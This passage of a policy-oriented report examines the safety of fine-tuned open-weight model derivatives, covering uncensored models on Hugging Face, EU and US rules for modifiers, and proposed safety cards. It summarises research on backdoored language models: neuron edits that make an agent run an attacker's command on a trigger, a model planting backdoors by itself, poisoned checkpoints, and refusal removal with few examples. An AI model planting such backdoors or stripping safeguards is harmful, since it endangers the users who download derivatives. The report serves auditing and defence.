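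Both studies also propose repairs based on the base model. Behrouzi and colleagues located neurons in the base model that respond to harmful requests, then retrained only those neurons in each derivative. This cut the average jailbreak success rate from 53.8% to 0.8%. Han and Takahashi calculated one small weight update from each base model and added it to the derivatives without further training. The update raised the small Llama models' safety scores by 8.5 points on average, but three of them got worse overall. Neither repair targets backdoors. A developer could publish such a repair with the base model, which might help careless modifiers, but a malicious modifier would not use it.

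### Models published without safeguards

Many developers remove safeguards openly. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose makers had deliberately weakened refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. 10a Labs found them by searching for keywords and using GPT-5 to sort the results. These are counts of repositories, so some may contain the same weights, and a keyword search misses models whose descriptions don't mention the change.

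Production rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338 after a tool released in late 2025 automated the work. Copies make removal much less effective because they remain available when Hugging Face or the original developer deletes the source. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies, mostly without making the original changes themselves. One of those accounts has since disappeared from the site.

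10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used or recommended these models. GPT-5 had sorted the models, while the researchers classified the projects. They labeled 411 (25%) explicitly malicious and found the purpose of the rest ambiguous. Most of these models don't need a sophisticated audit because their makers advertise how they changed them.

### Attacks in use and demonstrations by researchers

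An attacker can put malicious code in a published model's files or teach the model a harmful behavior. Some older file formats can contain code that a computer runs while loading the model. Software can scan for such code, and newer formats avoid the problem by storing only numbers. Teaching the model a harmful behavior, by contrast, leaves only ordinary-looking weights in the files.

In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two releases of a Microsoft software package for building AI agents contained code that stole login credentials whenever Python started. The attack involved no model file or learned behavior, but it reached the kind of developer who also downloads models.

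The recent evidence on learned backdoors comes from demonstrations. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) shows that editing fewer than ten neurons can give a capable agent a hidden harmful behavior. The edited agent runs an attacker's command when it encounters the trigger, and the method requires no retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents could spot the unusual edits. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), a commercial language model planted backdoors in published models by itself. The researchers worked only on their own copies and used a harmless rule that reversed judgments of whether a text was positive or negative.

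Two days after its neuron study, Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) can make coding agents run malicious code. The danger is realistic because coding agents often have permission to run commands on their users' machines, but explaining how an attack can work doesn't show that anyone has carried it out.

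There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using a learned backdoor in a published language model against its users. Even when researchers test their detectors on backdoored models they didn't make themselves, those models tend to come from other researchers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for example, used four backdoors planted for the study and others from earlier research, including two poisoned Llama 2 models.

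The lack of confirmed cases may partly mean that attackers have easier options, such as stealing passwords with ordinary malware. But it is weak evidence that published models have no backdoors, because few people would be able to notice one. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* warns that standard leaderboard tests don't catch small edits to the weights. Existing scanners have worked mainly on simple triggers or when the auditor knew what behavior to look for. A victim who finds a security hole in code that a model wrote would probably assume the model had made a mistake, since models without backdoors also write insecure code.

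Even a clean record from a random sample proves little if the tests miss most backdoors. When an auditor has only a probability d of detecting a backdoor that is present, the earlier limit of 3/n on the share of unsafe derivatives becomes about

3 / (n × d)

For an audit of 1,000 derivatives with a detection rate of 10%, the upper limit is 3%, or about 5,100 models in a family of 170,000. The real number could well be zero, but the audit couldn't show that.

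### When EU law treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act gives duties to the provider of a general-purpose AI model, including technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), and providers of such models must also evaluate and reduce those risks. Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the modification is significant. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a test based on computing power:

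compute used for the modification > one third of the compute used to train the original model

The guidelines are not binding, and the one-third figure is an indication rather than a strict limit. A modifier who crosses it has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

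6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model with LoRA on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them four times, for a total of 10 million tokens. The same formula, which somewhat overestimates the cost of LoRA, gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The threshold is 500,000 times higher. To reach it, the modifier would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens.

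If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is about 70,000 times the compute of this LoRA run.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a regulatory blind spot because removing safeguards takes very little computing power. Qi and colleagues needed ten examples to do it for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten passes through ten examples of 500 tokens each would use one hundred-millionth of the threshold compute for the 8-billion-parameter model above.

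The rule still makes some sense, because compute is fairly easy to estimate and a student who fine-tunes a model on recipes shouldn't have to meet the duties of a large AI company. However, the experiments show that compute is a very poor measure of how far a model's behavior changed. A behavioral test would be closer to what regulators care about, but someone would have to run it on every derivative to find out which ones the law covers.

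Other rules can apply when someone puts the derivative to use. Gomes notes that the EU's revised product liability directive can make companies that deploy a modified model liable for harm, and that the AI Act also has rules for finished systems, which vary with how the systems are used. In practice, the company that builds a product with a small fine-tune is therefore more likely to be responsible for checking it than the person who trained it, even though the company may know nothing about the training data.

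US rules cover even fewer modifiers. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Chae and colleagues point out that this leaves out most open-weight models, let alone their derivatives.

### A safety document for one checkpoint

Chae and colleagues propose filling part of this gap with a safety card, a standard document that would accompany each published model. Their template, published in August 2026, states that the safety properties on a card apply only to one release and checkpoint. It requires anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model to update or replace the card with new evaluations. They can refer to the base model's card but can't copy it word for word.

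The card has space for developers to list the models that influenced the new one, including any that wrote its training data or judged its answers. Developers can also report whether they compared the derivative's safety with the base model's, and how the derivative responds to direct requests, role play and gradual escalation. For open-weight models, the card also has space for the estimated effort needed to bypass the safeguards, where a developer who had run fine-tuning tests like OpenAI's could report the results. After any further fine-tuning, the minimum recommendation is a spot check of the most important safety scenarios.

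This template is voluntary, despite the word "must". Chae and colleagues want licenses and acceptable-use rules to support it, but 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models they examined had permissive open-source licenses, which leave almost no room for restrictions on use. Only 21.2% of the model cards referred to an acceptable-use policy.

Critics of mandatory disclosure argue that it often burdens the people who write the documents without helping the people who read them. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of a safety card are developers with technical knowledge, and they make numerical safety benchmarks optional. They don't estimate how much work the cards would take. About 200 new Qwen derivatives appear each day, so one hour of work on each would occupy 25 people full time for that family alone. Automated tests could do much of this work, but the template also includes questions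 about the history of the data, which a hobbyist who used someone else's dataset may be unable to answer.

Another objection is that developers would be grading their own models. Chae and colleagues accept this and suggest that outside auditors or the hosting site verify some of the claims. They also concede that license violations are hard to detect and to pursue across borders. Their alternatives to lawsuits include warnings before a download, reports from users, and the removal of models that people repeatedly misuse. 10a Labs found many copies, which suggests that removal would often come too late.

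The proposal would probably help careless modifiers most, since a short test could show them that their medical assistant had stopped refusing dangerous requests. A deceived modifier could fill in every line honestly and still publish a backdoor, because a spot check is unlikely to include the trigger. A malicious modifier could copy the answers from an honest card. But even from an incomplete card, the next user could learn which base model to compare the derivative with, and many of the better methods for auditing a derivative start with that comparison.
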